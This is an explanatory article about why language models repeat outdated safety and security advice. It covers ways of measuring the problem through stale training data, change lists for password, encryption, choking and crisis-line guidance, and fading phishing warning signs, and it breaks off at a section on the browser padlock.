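# Outdated safety and security advice in language models: how to find it, measure it and correct it

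## What outdated safety advice is and why models repeat it

Large language models learn from text written over several decades, and some of the safety and security advice in that text is outdated. Experts withdrew some of it after concluding that it did little or caused harm. Other advice worked until attackers or technology changed. A model that repeats such advice gives its user wrong information that was once respected and that many texts support.

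The monthly password change is a well-documented case of outdated advice. For decades, organisations made people choose a new password every month or so, believing this kept intruders out. Gene Spafford, a computer security researcher, criticised the rule in *Security Myths and Passwords* (April 2006), a post on the blog of CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre. He traced it, "as best as I can find", to contractors for the US Department of Defense in the days of mainframes without networks. The main worry then was cracking, in which an attacker uses a computer to try every possible password. The contractors apparently estimated that their own mainframe would need several months to do this, so they required a change every month, before a search could finish. The rule was fairly sensible for that machine. Then it went into written policy, other organisations adopted it, and auditors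 began to check for it.

By 2006 the assumptions behind the estimate no longer held, because attackers could use whole networks of hijacked computers to crack passwords. Spafford also listed seven ways a password can fail, from snooping on a network to a user telling someone, and argued that a scheduled change helps only against guessing and weak cracking. If a password fails in any of the other ways, it needs changing at once rather than at the next scheduled date.

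In CERIAS's *New Myths for Old* (2026), a post for the twentieth anniversary of the first, Spafford estimates that the myth was already about thirty years old in 2006. He notes that NIST, the US standards agency, formally retired the guidance only in 2017. Text recommending monthly password changes therefore had about forty years to accumulate.

### What counts as outdated

Outdated advice is advice that was once accepted or effective but that a competent current source would no longer give for the same situation. Some advice becomes outdated because experts change their minds, as they did about the password rule. Other advice relies on a warning sign, which is an observable feature, such as a spelling mistake or an odd blink, that people use to judge that something is fake or dangerous. A warning sign may stop working without any official announcement.

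The phrase "for the same situation" matters too. A password that has just been stolen still needs changing, so a model that tells the victim to change it is giving current advice. Lead exposure is a harder example. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The model relied on less protective US workplace standards and did not mention that 15 had become the European Union's limit in February 2024. They count this as outdated knowledge, which it would be for a factory in Poland. But the EU limit does not apply in Ohio, so the complaint about the same answer there would have to be that the model did not ask where the factory was.

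Outdated advice is easy to confuse with two other kinds of bad answer. A model may invent something, such as a NIST publication that does not exist, or it may give advice that no competent source ever gave, such as emailing a password to the bank so that the bank can check it. Evaluators need to keep these apart from outdated advice because the usual checks work differently on them. A search for sources will find none for an invented publication but plenty for the monthly password change, some of them from reputable organisations.

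There is some evidence that the difference also exists inside the models. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, put 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners to six openly available models, using dated records of who held each post and when. They sorted wrong answers by whether the name had ever been right. Then they trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to tell two groups apart: answers naming a real former holder, and answers matching nobody on record. It scored 0.96 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (A name that matches nobody may only mean a gap in the records, so the second group is not pure invention.)

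Elbadry and colleagues call a wrong answer an anachronism when the fact changed before the model's training data ended but the model still gives the old answer. For example, Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but when asked who owned the laptop maker Dynabook in 2020, it answered Toshiba instead of Sharp. The advice to change passwords monthly would be an anachronism for any current model. One proposed remedy, a detector built on the main classifier in the same work, would probably miss this advice. The classifier flags facts that changed after the training data ended, and it gave anachronisms lower scores than old answers about those facts.

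### Training data, cutoffs and retrieval

A model learns from its training data, which is text and now also images and other material. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 describes a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (artificially generated text). The knowledge cutoff is the date a developer gives as the end of the training data. The release date, when the public first gets the model, is later, often by months.

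After release, a model's stored information stays fixed until the developer trains it further. A closed-book answer uses only that information. Retrieval fetches documents, usually by web search, and gives them to the model before it answers. It can supply a rule that changed last week, but it can also return a page from 2009. The model may not search at all if a question seems timeless, such as how to keep an email account safe.

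The stated cutoffs of current models are recent. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, a little over five months before early December 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026, a gap of seven months. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), gives March 2026 but says users may find that the model's knowledge stops at January 2025 in some domains. The card does not list those domains, where the gap is 22 months instead of eight.

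Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* distinguishes the end of a model's training data from its "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026, both dates are June 2026. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable cutoff of February 2025, five months before the July 2025 date that Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives for the end of its training data.

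None of these dates would explain why a model recommends monthly password changes. NIST dropped the rule about nine years before the cutoffs of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so the training data of both almost certainly contains the correction many times. The explanation must lie in the rest of the training data and in how the model uses it.

### How old advice outlasts its correction

People rarely take down a page when its advice becomes outdated, and most authors don't add a correction either. LOPSA's *In defense of password expiration* (2006), one of the replies to Spafford, is still online on the blogs of a system administrators' association. Its author has since added a note at the top withdrawing the claim that password expiration is useful, but the original argument remains below it. Any copy made before then contains the argument without the note.

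Suppose that people publish 1,000 pages a year recommending a rule for 20 years. Then experts reverse the rule, the old pages stop coming, and people publish 1,500 pages a year recommending the new rule. After two years there are 20,000 old pages and 3,000 new ones, so a developer who collects them all gets a set in which only 13% recommend the new rule. Even at the higher publication rate, the new pages would take more than 13 years from the change to match the old ones in number. The example also assumes that people stop recommending the old rule immediately, which is optimistic given how long the password rule lasted after critics challenged it.

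The 13% is a share of pages, though, not the chance of a good answer. One reason the two can differ is that the 13% counts each page once, while real training data contains copies that are spread unevenly over time.

Jesse Dodge and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a collection of web pages from a given date contains a good deal of older text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) confirmed this and measured how it affects a model's knowledge. They defined a model's effective cutoff for a given source as the date that its knowledge of that source matches best, which may differ from the cutoff the developer states. To find it, they took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well various models predicted each version, using perplexity, the exponential of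 the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each successive piece of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. For each month, they trimmed the extreme values and averaged the rest across articles, then took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

The RedPajama models' knowledge of Wikipedia best matched versions from mid-2019, even though their training data included a full copy from 2023. Anyone relying on the documentation would have been wrong by almost four years. Because the training data is public, Cheng and colleagues could look for the reason. They found that over 80% of its Wikipedia articles were versions from before 2023.

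Most of those came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Common Crawl releases its collections in batches dated by when the pages were collected, and a batch from 2023 contained many versions of articles from as far back as 2016. A developer who adds the newest batch to update a model therefore also adds a lot of old text.

Developers try to remove duplicates from training data, but *Dated Data* documents how these attempts fail. The C4 dataset's filter discarded repeats of any three-sentence passage, yet it kept two documents that differed only in their blank spaces. The RefinedWeb dataset excluded everything hosted at Wikipedia's own address but still included Wikipedia articles from other sites. Sometimes a changed citation number was enough to get a second copy past the filter. Cheng and colleagues did not look at security checklists, but an old one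 that a hundred company help desks had pasted into their own pages, each with a different phone number, would be hard to remove for the same reason.

A developer can also move the effective cutoff later by repeating recent pages. The makers of the Pile, an older dataset, deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on the Pile had a sharp effective cutoff at exactly that month. Cheng and colleagues then examined a version of one of these models, Pythia, trained with the duplicates removed. The sharp match disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. Because this compares two versions of the same model, it is the best evidence in the paper that the mix of copies causes the lag. It also shows that a plain page count can mislead. In the made-up example, giving the pages with the new rule triple weight raises their share from 13% to 31%, while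 keeping two copies of each old page instead lowers it to 7%.

For *New York Times* articles, however, the effective cutoffs did agree with the stated ones. A newspaper article mostly stays unchanged after publication, and the next day's news is a separate article, so there are few competing versions. Safety guidance seems more like Wikipedia, because people revise the answer to the same question over time. Its lag is probably closer to the Wikipedia figure, though this estimate rests on analogy rather than measurement.

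### Which version comes out

A model can repeat the old rule even when its training data contains plenty of text stating the new one. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in whatever document it is given. If a page from 2008 recommends changing passwords monthly and a page from 2018 advises against it, the model learns to continue both. Usually nothing marks the newer advice as a replacement for the older, and a user who asks how often to change a password gives no hint of the year either.

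Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues called this state temporal chaos and measured it in *Set the Clock* (2024). They built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023, and scored the models' replies against the answer for every year. Llama 2's replies most closely matched the answers for 2019, although its training cutoff was September 2022.

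That could mean that the model had never properly learned the 2022 answers. So Zhao and colleagues gave it a little further training on questions with their 2022 answers, using only questions it already answered correctly in at least some attempts. They left all dates out of the prompts and tested on questions from entirely different Wikipedia pages, so the extra training could not have supplied the facts. The score on the 2022 answers rose by up to 62%. Practice at giving short answers might explain some of that gain, but training the same model towards 2010 raised its score on the 2010 answers to as much as 2.8 times the original, which is hard to explain by practice. The model had therefore learned many of the 2022 answers but was not giving them in response to ordinary questions.

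A page count also leaves out the later stages of training, when developers train the model on example conversations and ratings of its answers. These stages can change which version of the advice the model gives without any change to the original stock of text, but not necessarily for the better. Zhao and colleagues also tested ChatGPT and Tülu 2, which had been through such stages, and both still did relatively better on answers from earlier years. If the people or models rating the answers give higher scores to those that recommend monthly password changes, the later stages could make the problem worse. A page count also treats every page that mentions the old rule as support for it, although some, like Spafford's, argue against it.

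The models in these two papers are old, and a model from late 2026 may not lag by three years as they did. Later research suggests that the gap between stated and effective cutoffs persisted in newer models, in a more complicated form. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik and colleagues used a language model to draw about 8,400 candidate questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, then selected by hand 1,713 about events that nobody could have predicted. They tested many models on these questions and used an algorithm to find dates at which the scores dropped. Claude Sonnet 4, which has a stated cutoff of January 2025, had two such dates. Its average score out of 2 was 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had one, September 2023, although Pęzik and colleagues give its declared cutoff as July 2024.

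They suggest that a double drop reflects separate stages of training. That may be right, but in their results five models from four different developers show a first drop in the same two weeks of February 2023. A shared source of web text, or some change in the questions around that date, would explain the coincidence at least as well. Refusals also make the results harder to interpret, because a refusal does not show that the model lacks the information, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer nearly half the questions in its middle period.

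Asking the model for its cutoff does not help. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, and xAI's Grok 4 gave November 2023, which is about a year before both the cutoff xAI states and the measured one.

News questions of this kind can show that a model has learned about the events of 2024, but not that it has stopped relying on the advice of 2004, because a news event has no older version competing with it. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) shows how firmly old and new versions can coexist in a model. In its experiments, models were told to answer as though their knowledge ended at an earlier date. This worked reasonably well when the question asked directly about something that came later. When the question depended on the later information without naming it, the instruction often failed and the newer knowledge affected the answer. So a date in the prompt influences which version a model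 uses, but not dependably.

Evaluators therefore cannot use a model's cutoff date as a substitute for testing what it knows. *FutureBench* (2026) contains 3,629 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2026. It sorts them by whether the event came before or after the models' stated cutoffs, but it determines what each model knows from its closed-book answers.

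## Listing the official advice that has changed

Before questioning a model, an evaluator has to know which advice has changed. A change list is a table with one row for each change. Each row gives the old advice, the current advice, the date the change took effect, the source, the place where the change applies, and the situations in which the old advice still holds, such as when a password has been stolen.

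The easiest rows to fill are those where an authority has published a revision, because a revision has a date and exact wording. Warning signs that stop working without an announcement have neither, so somebody has to measure whether they still work. The details of a published revision are still easy to get wrong.

### Passwords

The password rows come from two editions of NIST's guidelines for organisations that run login systems. *Special Publication 800-63B* came out in June 2017. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), which NIST's review board approved on 30 May 2025, replaced it. Organisations outside the US government may follow the guidelines voluntarily.

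NIST's older password guidance recommends against requiring scheduled password changes, and the current edition prohibits it. In standards documents, "should not" marks a recommendation and "shall not" a prohibition. riffraff's *NIST to forbid requirement of specific passwords character composition*, a post on a discussion site, presented the coming ban on rules about mixing character types as news. A commenter replied that this had been in the guidance since at least 2017, and quoted the old text on both character rules and scheduled changes. In that text, services "SHOULD NOT require memorized secrets to be changed arbitrarily (e.g., periodically)". The current text, NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, uses "SHALL NOT" for both.

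The row on scheduled password changes therefore needs two dates. NIST stopped recommending them in 2017, which is the date that matters to someone asking how often to change a password. An organisation that follows NIST and wants to know whether it may still require them also needs the 2025 date, when NIST went from advising against the practice to forbidding it.

NIST also changed its rule on password length. The 2017 minimum was eight characters. *NIST Recommends Some Common-Sense Password Rules*, on Schneier on Security, reproduces the draft text, which still required eight but recommended 15. The final version requires at least 15 when the password is the only thing protecting the account, and at least eight when the user must also supply a second proof of identity, such as a code from a device. An evaluator who worked from the draft would therefore have got the rule wrong. The statement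 "NIST requires at least eight characters" is now outdated only for accounts protected by a password alone.

Both editions require services to force a password change when there is evidence of compromise. NIST's frequently asked questions on the 2017 edition, *NIST Special Publication 800-63*, explain that routine changes do little because attackers who have an old password can try the same common alterations that its owner would make. Willison, a software developer, noted on his weblog in 2018 that people choose "Winter2018" when an employer demands a new password every three months with a capital letter and a number.

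In *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, Hickford (2024) asked NIST to add the sentence "Passwords SHALL NOT expire" because many security professionals he had worked with still mistakenly thought NIST recommended expiry. NIST did not add the sentence to the final rule. A model that attributes the old rule to NIST may therefore be repeating a mistake that people were still making well after 2017.

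The current text contains at least one more change that belongs on the list. Some login systems used to show a code on two devices and ask the user to confirm that the codes matched. NIST no longer accepts this method, because attackers can send repeated requests until a tired user approves one. The user must now transfer the code from one device to the other.

### Encryption

Encryption advice changed in the first week of December 2026 and may well change again soon. Browsers, banks and messaging apps rely on public-key cryptography. Its older forms include RSA and elliptic curves, both of which a large enough quantum computer could break. NIST has therefore standardised replacements, called post-quantum cryptography. The main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on a secret key, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures.

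Many organisations had planned to make this move over several years, and some experts distrusted the marketing behind it. In an April 2026 post for CERIAS, Spafford predicted that quantum computing would be the next security myth and complained that vendors were selling "quantum-safe" products well before anyone agreed on when the threat would arrive.

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the US government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices gave as their reason that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on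 transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of their unreleased models had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms. Both companies also brought forward the migration of their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, from several years away to the first half of 2027. The next day NIST (2026) stated that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with high-risk systems.

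Recording "256-bit elliptic curves are safe" as old advice would mean relying on a cryptography engineer's inference. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded on the day of the advisory that these curves, which secure most web connections, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Valsorda inferred this from the algorithms that the NSA told operators to look for, which include the common 256-bit curves but not RSA or the larger curve P-384.

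Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, gave a more innocent explanation. The NSA usually approves only one algorithm of each broad type, so leaving one out does not amount to calling it insecure. That explains much of the list, but it is a weaker explanation for a footnote Valsorda quotes, in which the NSA tolerates 2,048-bit RSA for some old systems. Valsorda quotes no similar allowance for using a 256-bit curve on its own.

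Valsorda may well be right. But as Matishak and Martin point out, the guidance does not describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened, and the NSA had not approved any of them for these networks anyway. Until an authority names an algorithm, the row should cover only the timetable. The old advice was to migrate over several years, and the current advice is to start now with the most critical systems. An answer from a model that calls 256-bit curves broken goes beyond any official statement.

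The NSA's position on hybrid key exchange is a clearer entry for the list. A hybrid combines an older method with a post-quantum one, so the connection stays secure as long as either is unbroken. According to Valsorda, the NSA had always recommended against hybrids but now allows them because the most widely available post-quantum option is a hybrid.

The signature scheme HAWK doesn't belong in a list of changed official advice, because no authority had yet recommended using it. It was only a candidate for a US standard when its designers withdrew it in July 2026, after Anthropic published an attack that effectively halved its key strength. A model that still calls HAWK a promising candidate is out of date, which matters to a developer choosing an algorithm, but it isn't repeating withdrawn advice.

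An evaluator can compare each row's date with the model's cutoff and report misses on later changes separately from failures on older ones, such as the password rule. For example, the December advice came after the cutoffs of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so neither model could give it in a closed-book answer.

### Choking

On 22 October 2025 the American Heart Association (2025) published the first full revision of its resuscitation guidelines since 2020. For a conscious adult who is choking, it now recommends alternating five back blows with five abdominal thrusts (the Heimlich manoeuvre) until the object comes out or the person becomes unresponsive.

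In the American Heart Association's flowchart for rescuers, *Adult Foreign-Body Airway Obstruction* (2025), the rescuer only encourages coughing and keeps watching if the person has no sign of a severe blockage (such as a weak cough, an inability to speak or a change in colour). If the person becomes unresponsive, the rescuer starts CPR, beginning with chest compressions. Chest thrusts replace abdominal thrusts in late pregnancy, or when the rescuer cannot reach around the person's abdomen. An answer that recommends chest thrusts for a heavily pregnant woman is therefore current.

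The old advice is harder to establish. The association's announcement says the previous guidelines had no choking guidance for adults, and that earlier guidance for children called for abdominal thrusts alone. Harvard Health's *What's new in the latest CPR guidelines?* makes the stronger claim that the 2025 guidelines are the first to cover choking in adults.

HMP Global Learning Network's *Addressing Recent Changes in AHA Guidelines on Choking in Adults and Children* gives a different history, in which both the American Heart Association and the American Red Cross taught back blows for people of all ages until the mid-1980s. Both dropped the blows for everyone except infants in 1986 at the urging of Henry Heimlich, who called them "death blows". The Red Cross brought them back in 2006, and the association followed almost twenty years later.

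This history is more plausible than "first ever", and it fits the announcement, which mentions only the previous guidelines. If it is right, the old advice was "abdominal thrusts alone". The 1986 date comes from a CPR training company's web page, so an evaluator should check it against a manual from that period before relying on it. The end date is well documented for the Heart Association. A model that recommends thrusts alone is about a year behind the association's advice but about twenty years behind the Red Cross's.

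A reader who skims the American Heart Association's later notice, *2025 Guidelines Updates*, could wrongly conclude that the old choking method is still valid. The notice describes the content of the association's community courses as still "valid and appropriate", just above a list that includes the new choking steps, but that description refers to helping someone in cardiac arrest.

### Crisis lines

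The advice to call a crisis line stays right, but the number or the service behind it can change. In July 2022 the United States moved its national suicide prevention line to 988. The old ten-digit number kept working, so a model that gives it is out of date, but the caller still reaches help.

In July 2025 the US government ended the option that let LGBTQ young people who called the 988 crisis line press 3 to reach specially trained counsellors. The main line stayed open, so a model can still recommend 988 to a gay teenager, but any mention of the specialist option is out of date. The National Eating Disorders Association closed its helpline in 2023, and sending someone there is the more harmful error because nobody will answer.

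A single "outdated" label would hide those differences, so these rows need a note on what happens to a person who follows the old advice. They also need checking more often than the others, because a service that closed for lack of funding can reopen when funding returns, while revised guidelines are rarely reversed that quickly. The evaluator should confirm the number and the service on the operator's page on the day of the test, and record that date in the row.

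Here are the main rows.

| Old advice | Current advice | Effective date | Source | Place | Where the old advice still holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change passwords on a schedule | Change them on evidence of compromise | June 2017 as a recommendation, 2025 as a requirement | NIST | US federal systems, voluntary elsewhere | A contract or regulator demands a schedule |
| Require at least 8 characters | Require at least 15 if the password is the only factor | 2025 | NIST | As above | The password is one of several factors |
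| Move to post-quantum encryption over several years | Start now, critical systems first | 2–3 December 2026 | NSA advisory, quoted by Valsorda; NIST | United States | Lower-risk systems can follow later |
| Give a choking adult abdominal thrusts alone | Alternate 5 back blows and 5 abdominal thrusts | 22 October 2025 | American Heart Association | United States, and courses that follow the association | None known |
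| Call the ten-digit suicide prevention number | Call 988 | July 2022 | Operator's own page | United States | The old number still connects, if the operator confirms it |
| Press 3 on 988 for LGBTQ youth counsellors | Call 988 | July 2025 | Operator's own page | United States | Only if the option has returned |
| Call the National Eating Disorders Association helpline | Contact a service that is open | 2023 | Association's own page | United States | None, unless the line reopens |

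### A ready-made list: the hacklore letter

For everyday security advice, an evaluator can start from an existing list. On 24 November 2025 Bob Lord, a former security chief at Yahoo and the Democratic National Committee, launched a campaign against "hacklore", his word for security folklore. CyberScoop's *This campaign aims to tackle persistent security myths* reported that more than 80 security professionals had signed its founding letter. They include Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

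*An Open Letter* (2025) names six pieces of advice to retire: avoid public Wi-Fi, never scan QR codes, never charge a device from a public USB port, turn off Bluetooth and the short-range radio used for contactless payment, regularly clear cookies, and regularly change passwords. The signatories instead recommend keeping important devices and apps updated, turning on multi-factor authentication, using long and unique passphrases, and letting a password manager create and store them.

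The reasons for the changes differ, so an evaluator should copy each one into its row. Public Wi-Fi became safer because modern products encrypt traffic even on open networks. The signatories argue that there are no verified cases of everyday users being affected by "juice jacking", in which a public charging port steals data or installs malware. One well-documented case would weaken this argument, because it relies on missing evidence. They do not deny that QR codes can lead to scams, but they say the danger lies in what people type into the site that opens.

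The letter is dated November 2025 but gives no dates for when each piece of advice became outdated. The advice about public Wi-Fi, for example, was not withdrawn on a particular day but gradually became unnecessary as encryption spread. An evaluator can enter "by November 2025" for such advice, but should not use that entry to calculate how many years behind a model is. The letter also covers only ordinary people and small businesses, not "high-risk individuals". A journalist targeted by a government may still have good reason to turn off Bluetooth, so a test question has to make clear who is asking.

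Low Entropy's *The Hacklore Letter and Privacy* accepts most of the letter. It agrees that the advice on Wi-Fi, USB ports, Bluetooth and password changes is now "very bad", with a reservation about simpler USB gadgets, some of which accept new software from anything they plug into. It disagrees with the letter about the privacy risk of QR codes. A QR code usually sits in one physical place, so scanning it reveals the visitor's location to the website. If several restaurants use the same ordering company, that company can build a record of where a customer eats and what they order.

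Low Entropy also thinks the signatories dismiss clearing cookies too quickly, since other tracking methods do not identify everyone. But the author sees no security benefit in clearing cookies, doesn't do it, and prefers private browsing windows. The objection therefore does not justify the old advice as security advice, but it does mean that a grader should check the reason a model gives. For example, "Avoid QR codes because scanning one will infect your phone" is outdated, while "Open QR codes in a private window if you don't want restaurants to track you" is reasonable.

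Some well-known organisations still give the old advice. *Google urges users to avoid public Wi-Fi* (Ngo, 2025) reports that on 11 November 2025 Google told Android and iPhone users to avoid public Wi-Fi where possible. The letter appeared less than two weeks later, and several senior Google security staff signed it. Communications of the ACM's *Juice Jacking* quotes a March 2025 Facebook post in which the US Transportation Security Administration told travellers not to plug phones directly into airport USB ports. The agency added "we've been told that's called" juice jacking, which suggests it had little expertise of its own on the subject.

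The Hacklore Newsletter found that the Better Business Bureau was still warning about juice jacking in early 2026. The Hacklore campaign also asks readers to report reputable organisations that publish outdated advice, and evaluators can use these reports to add rows to their lists. Because such organisations still publish outdated advice, a model using web search may find it on a respectable page published last year.

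### Hard cases

When authorities disagree, an evaluator should first check whether they are addressing the same people. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that after the NSA called for immediate action, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommended "a measured approach" for most users and systems, but urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up. The two agencies may therefore agree about a defence contractor, while a small shop in Leeds has no reason to follow the NSA's timetable. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that NIST, rather than the NSA, should speak for the US government on such matters. For civilian systems, NIST's statement is the better source because NIST sets the civilian standards.

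Sometimes sources really do disagree. Between 2006 and October 2025, the Red Cross and the Heart Association in the United States gave different advice on how to help a choking adult. A fair grader would have accepted either answer in that period and left the row out of the outdated-answer rate. The Wi-Fi row is less clear. The signatories know much more about the subject than the travel agency does, but Google's warning is harder to dismiss. It seems reasonable to keep the row, label it "expert consensus, no official withdrawal", and report results with and without such rows.

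Compliance rules can require a practice that experts have abandoned. NIST's guidelines do not bind private companies, and other bodies may take years to update their rules. PCI DSS version 4, the payment card industry's security standard, still accepts changing passwords every 90 days as one way to comply where a password is the only factor. A shop's IT manager who asks how to pass a card-security audit needs to be told about this option, but the best answer would add that the schedule does little for security and that a second factor removes the need for it. The last field of the password row covers this case if the test question mentions the audit.

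Other advice depends on the country. The crisis line number 988 works in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Australian first-aid courses have long taught chest thrusts instead of abdominal thrusts for choking adults, so an answer that is correct there can be wrong in the United States. An evaluator can name the country in the question or leave it out to see whether the model asks, and should score these two tests separately.

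Changes announced in advance need two dates, the date of the announcement and the date the change takes effect. Otto reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. A model should describe this rule as upcoming before that date and as in force from then on. News reports can also disagree about a deadline. Otto writes that an executive order moved the federal deadline for completing the transition from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin write that agencies have until 2035 to finish, but that the most valuable systems have earlier deadlines of 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for digital signatures. The second account is more specific and may explain the first, but the evaluator should read the order itself before adding the row.

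### Keeping scores comparable

A change list has to grow, and the added rows can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model gives the old advice as current on 6 of a list's 40 rows, an outdated-answer rate of 15%. If the evaluator adds 10 recent changes and the model gives the old advice on 7 of them, its rate rises to 13 out of 50, or 26%, although its rate on the original 40 rows is still 15%.

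The remedy is to number and freeze each release of the list, and to publish the release number with every score. To compare a new model with an old one, the evaluator uses only the rows that were in both tests and whose correct answers have not changed since the first. New rows get a separate score until at least two models have been tested on them.

Each row also needs a permanent identifier, and nobody should overwrite its contents. When advice changes again, the evaluator adds an end date to the old row and opens a new one. A model that gave eight characters as NIST's minimum password length in 2024 was right at the time. If the evaluator replaced "8" with "15" in the existing row, regrading the saved answers would wrongly mark that answer as outdated.

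If a row in the list relied on a faulty source, such as an article claiming that nobody had ever issued choking advice for adults, the old scores were wrong too. The evaluator should correct the row in a new release, regrade the saved answers and publish the old and new scores together. Regrading requires the full answers, with the date and exact model version for each. The evaluator also needs saved copies of the source pages, because organisations edit pages in place. For example, an update to Soghoian's post of 4 December added NIST's statement.

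## Measuring when a warning sign stops working

An evaluator has to measure whether a warning sign still works, because no authority sets a date for withdrawing it. Misspellings, odd blinks and flat voices help people spot fakes only while fakes still contain them, and the people who make fakes switch to better tools at different times. A sign may therefore fade over several years, or disappear from one kind of fake but remain in another.

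### A warning sign as a diagnostic test

Like a medical test, a warning sign misses some real cases and raises some false alarms. Its hit rate is the share of fakes that show the sign, and its false-alarm rate is the share of genuine items that show it. Users want to know how likely a particular message is to be a scam, which depends on both rates and on how common scams are among the messages they receive.

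If *p* is that share, *h* is the hit rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the chance that a message with the sign is a scam is *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The same formula works for a message without the sign, with 1 − *h* in place of *h* and 1 − *f* in place of *f*.

The table applies this to 1,000 messages, of which 200 are scams. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | While the sign works | After it has faded |
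|---|---|---|
| Scams with misspellings | 120 of 200 (60%) | 16 of 200 (8%) |
| Honest messages with misspellings | 40 of 800 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Chance that a misspelled message is a scam | 120 of 160 (75%) | 16 of 56 (29%) |
| Chance that a clean message is a scam | 80 of 840 (about 10%) | 184 of 944 (about 20%) |

The drop from 75% to 29% is the larger change, but it does less damage, because a misspelled message is still more suspicious than the average one and distrusting it is reasonable. Trusting clean messages does more damage, since it used to let 80 scams through and now lets 184 through. The 20% risk in a clean message is also just the share of scams among all messages, so finding no misspellings tells the reader almost nothing. Outdated advice about a warning sign therefore does harm mainly by falsely reassuring people when the sign is absent.

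Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives a measure of a warning sign's usefulness that does not depend on how common scams are. In the example, this ratio falls from 12 to 1.6. At a ratio of 1, the sign is useless because it appears equally often in fakes and genuine items.

Real figures for a single sign are hard to get. An evaluator could count misspellings in a year's worth of reported scams, but people report the scams they notice, and careless ones are easier to notice, so the hit rate would come out too high. Researchers more often collect or make fakes, mix them with genuine items and ask people to sort them. A hit is then a fake that someone calls fake, and a false alarm is a genuine item that someone calls fake. These rates describe people using every sign they can find, so poor rates mean that no visible or audible sign is helping ordinary people much, but good rates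 don't show which sign helped.

### Spelling and grammar in phishing email

Many phishing emails used to contain obvious mistakes, so people were advised to look for them. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) describes phishing emails from before language models as often easy to identify by their grammar and spelling. Most people who received those emails would agree, but this is a recollection, and it doesn't measure what share of phishing emails could be caught this way.

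Official advice about bad grammar as a sign of phishing has changed gradually. A postcard from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2021), listed misspelling and poor grammar among the signs without qualification. CISA's *Avoid Phishing Scams with Three Simple Tips* (2023) kept the sign but added "less common" in brackets. CISA's web page *Recognize and Report Phishing* now says that bad grammar "used to be" a common sign and tells readers to look for others. An evaluator can use these texts to date the change in advice, though the sign itself may have started to become less reliable earlier.

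The best evidence on why spelling and grammar mistakes faded as a warning sign comes from an analysis of real malicious email by researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks. They found that AI now writes over half of spam, Columbia Engineering reported. According to the lead author, attackers mainly use it for "reducing typos and grammatical errors", which the old advice told people to look for, and have not changed their strategies much. They still need the victim to click, pay or reveal something, so urgency and unexpected requests remain useful signs. However, spam includes a lot of ordinary junk, and the figure doesn't show what share of phishing emails still contain mistakes.

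A field experiment suggests that generic content may be the next warning sign to fade. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. Generic emails had a click rate of 3.9%. For other recipients, an automated web search looked up the person's email address, and openly available language models used the results to build a profile and write a tailored email, for about three cents each. These emails had a click rate of 10.0%, and the few that people personalised by hand reached 24.2%.

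The tailored emails outperformed the generic ones whether a person or a model had written the generic ones, so good prose alone does not explain the advantage. The personal details probably do. CISA's 2021 postcard also listed "generic greetings" as a sign of phishing. Updating the old advice from "look for misspellings" to "look for generic greetings" would replace a weakened sign with one that an attacker can now remove for three cents.

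### The browser padlock

In the padlock example, the warning sign is a missing padlock. A padlock in the address bar means that the browser has encrypted the connection using HTTPS, the secure form of the web's protocol, and that the site holds a certificate for the domain name shown. It doesn't show whether the domain's owner is honest.

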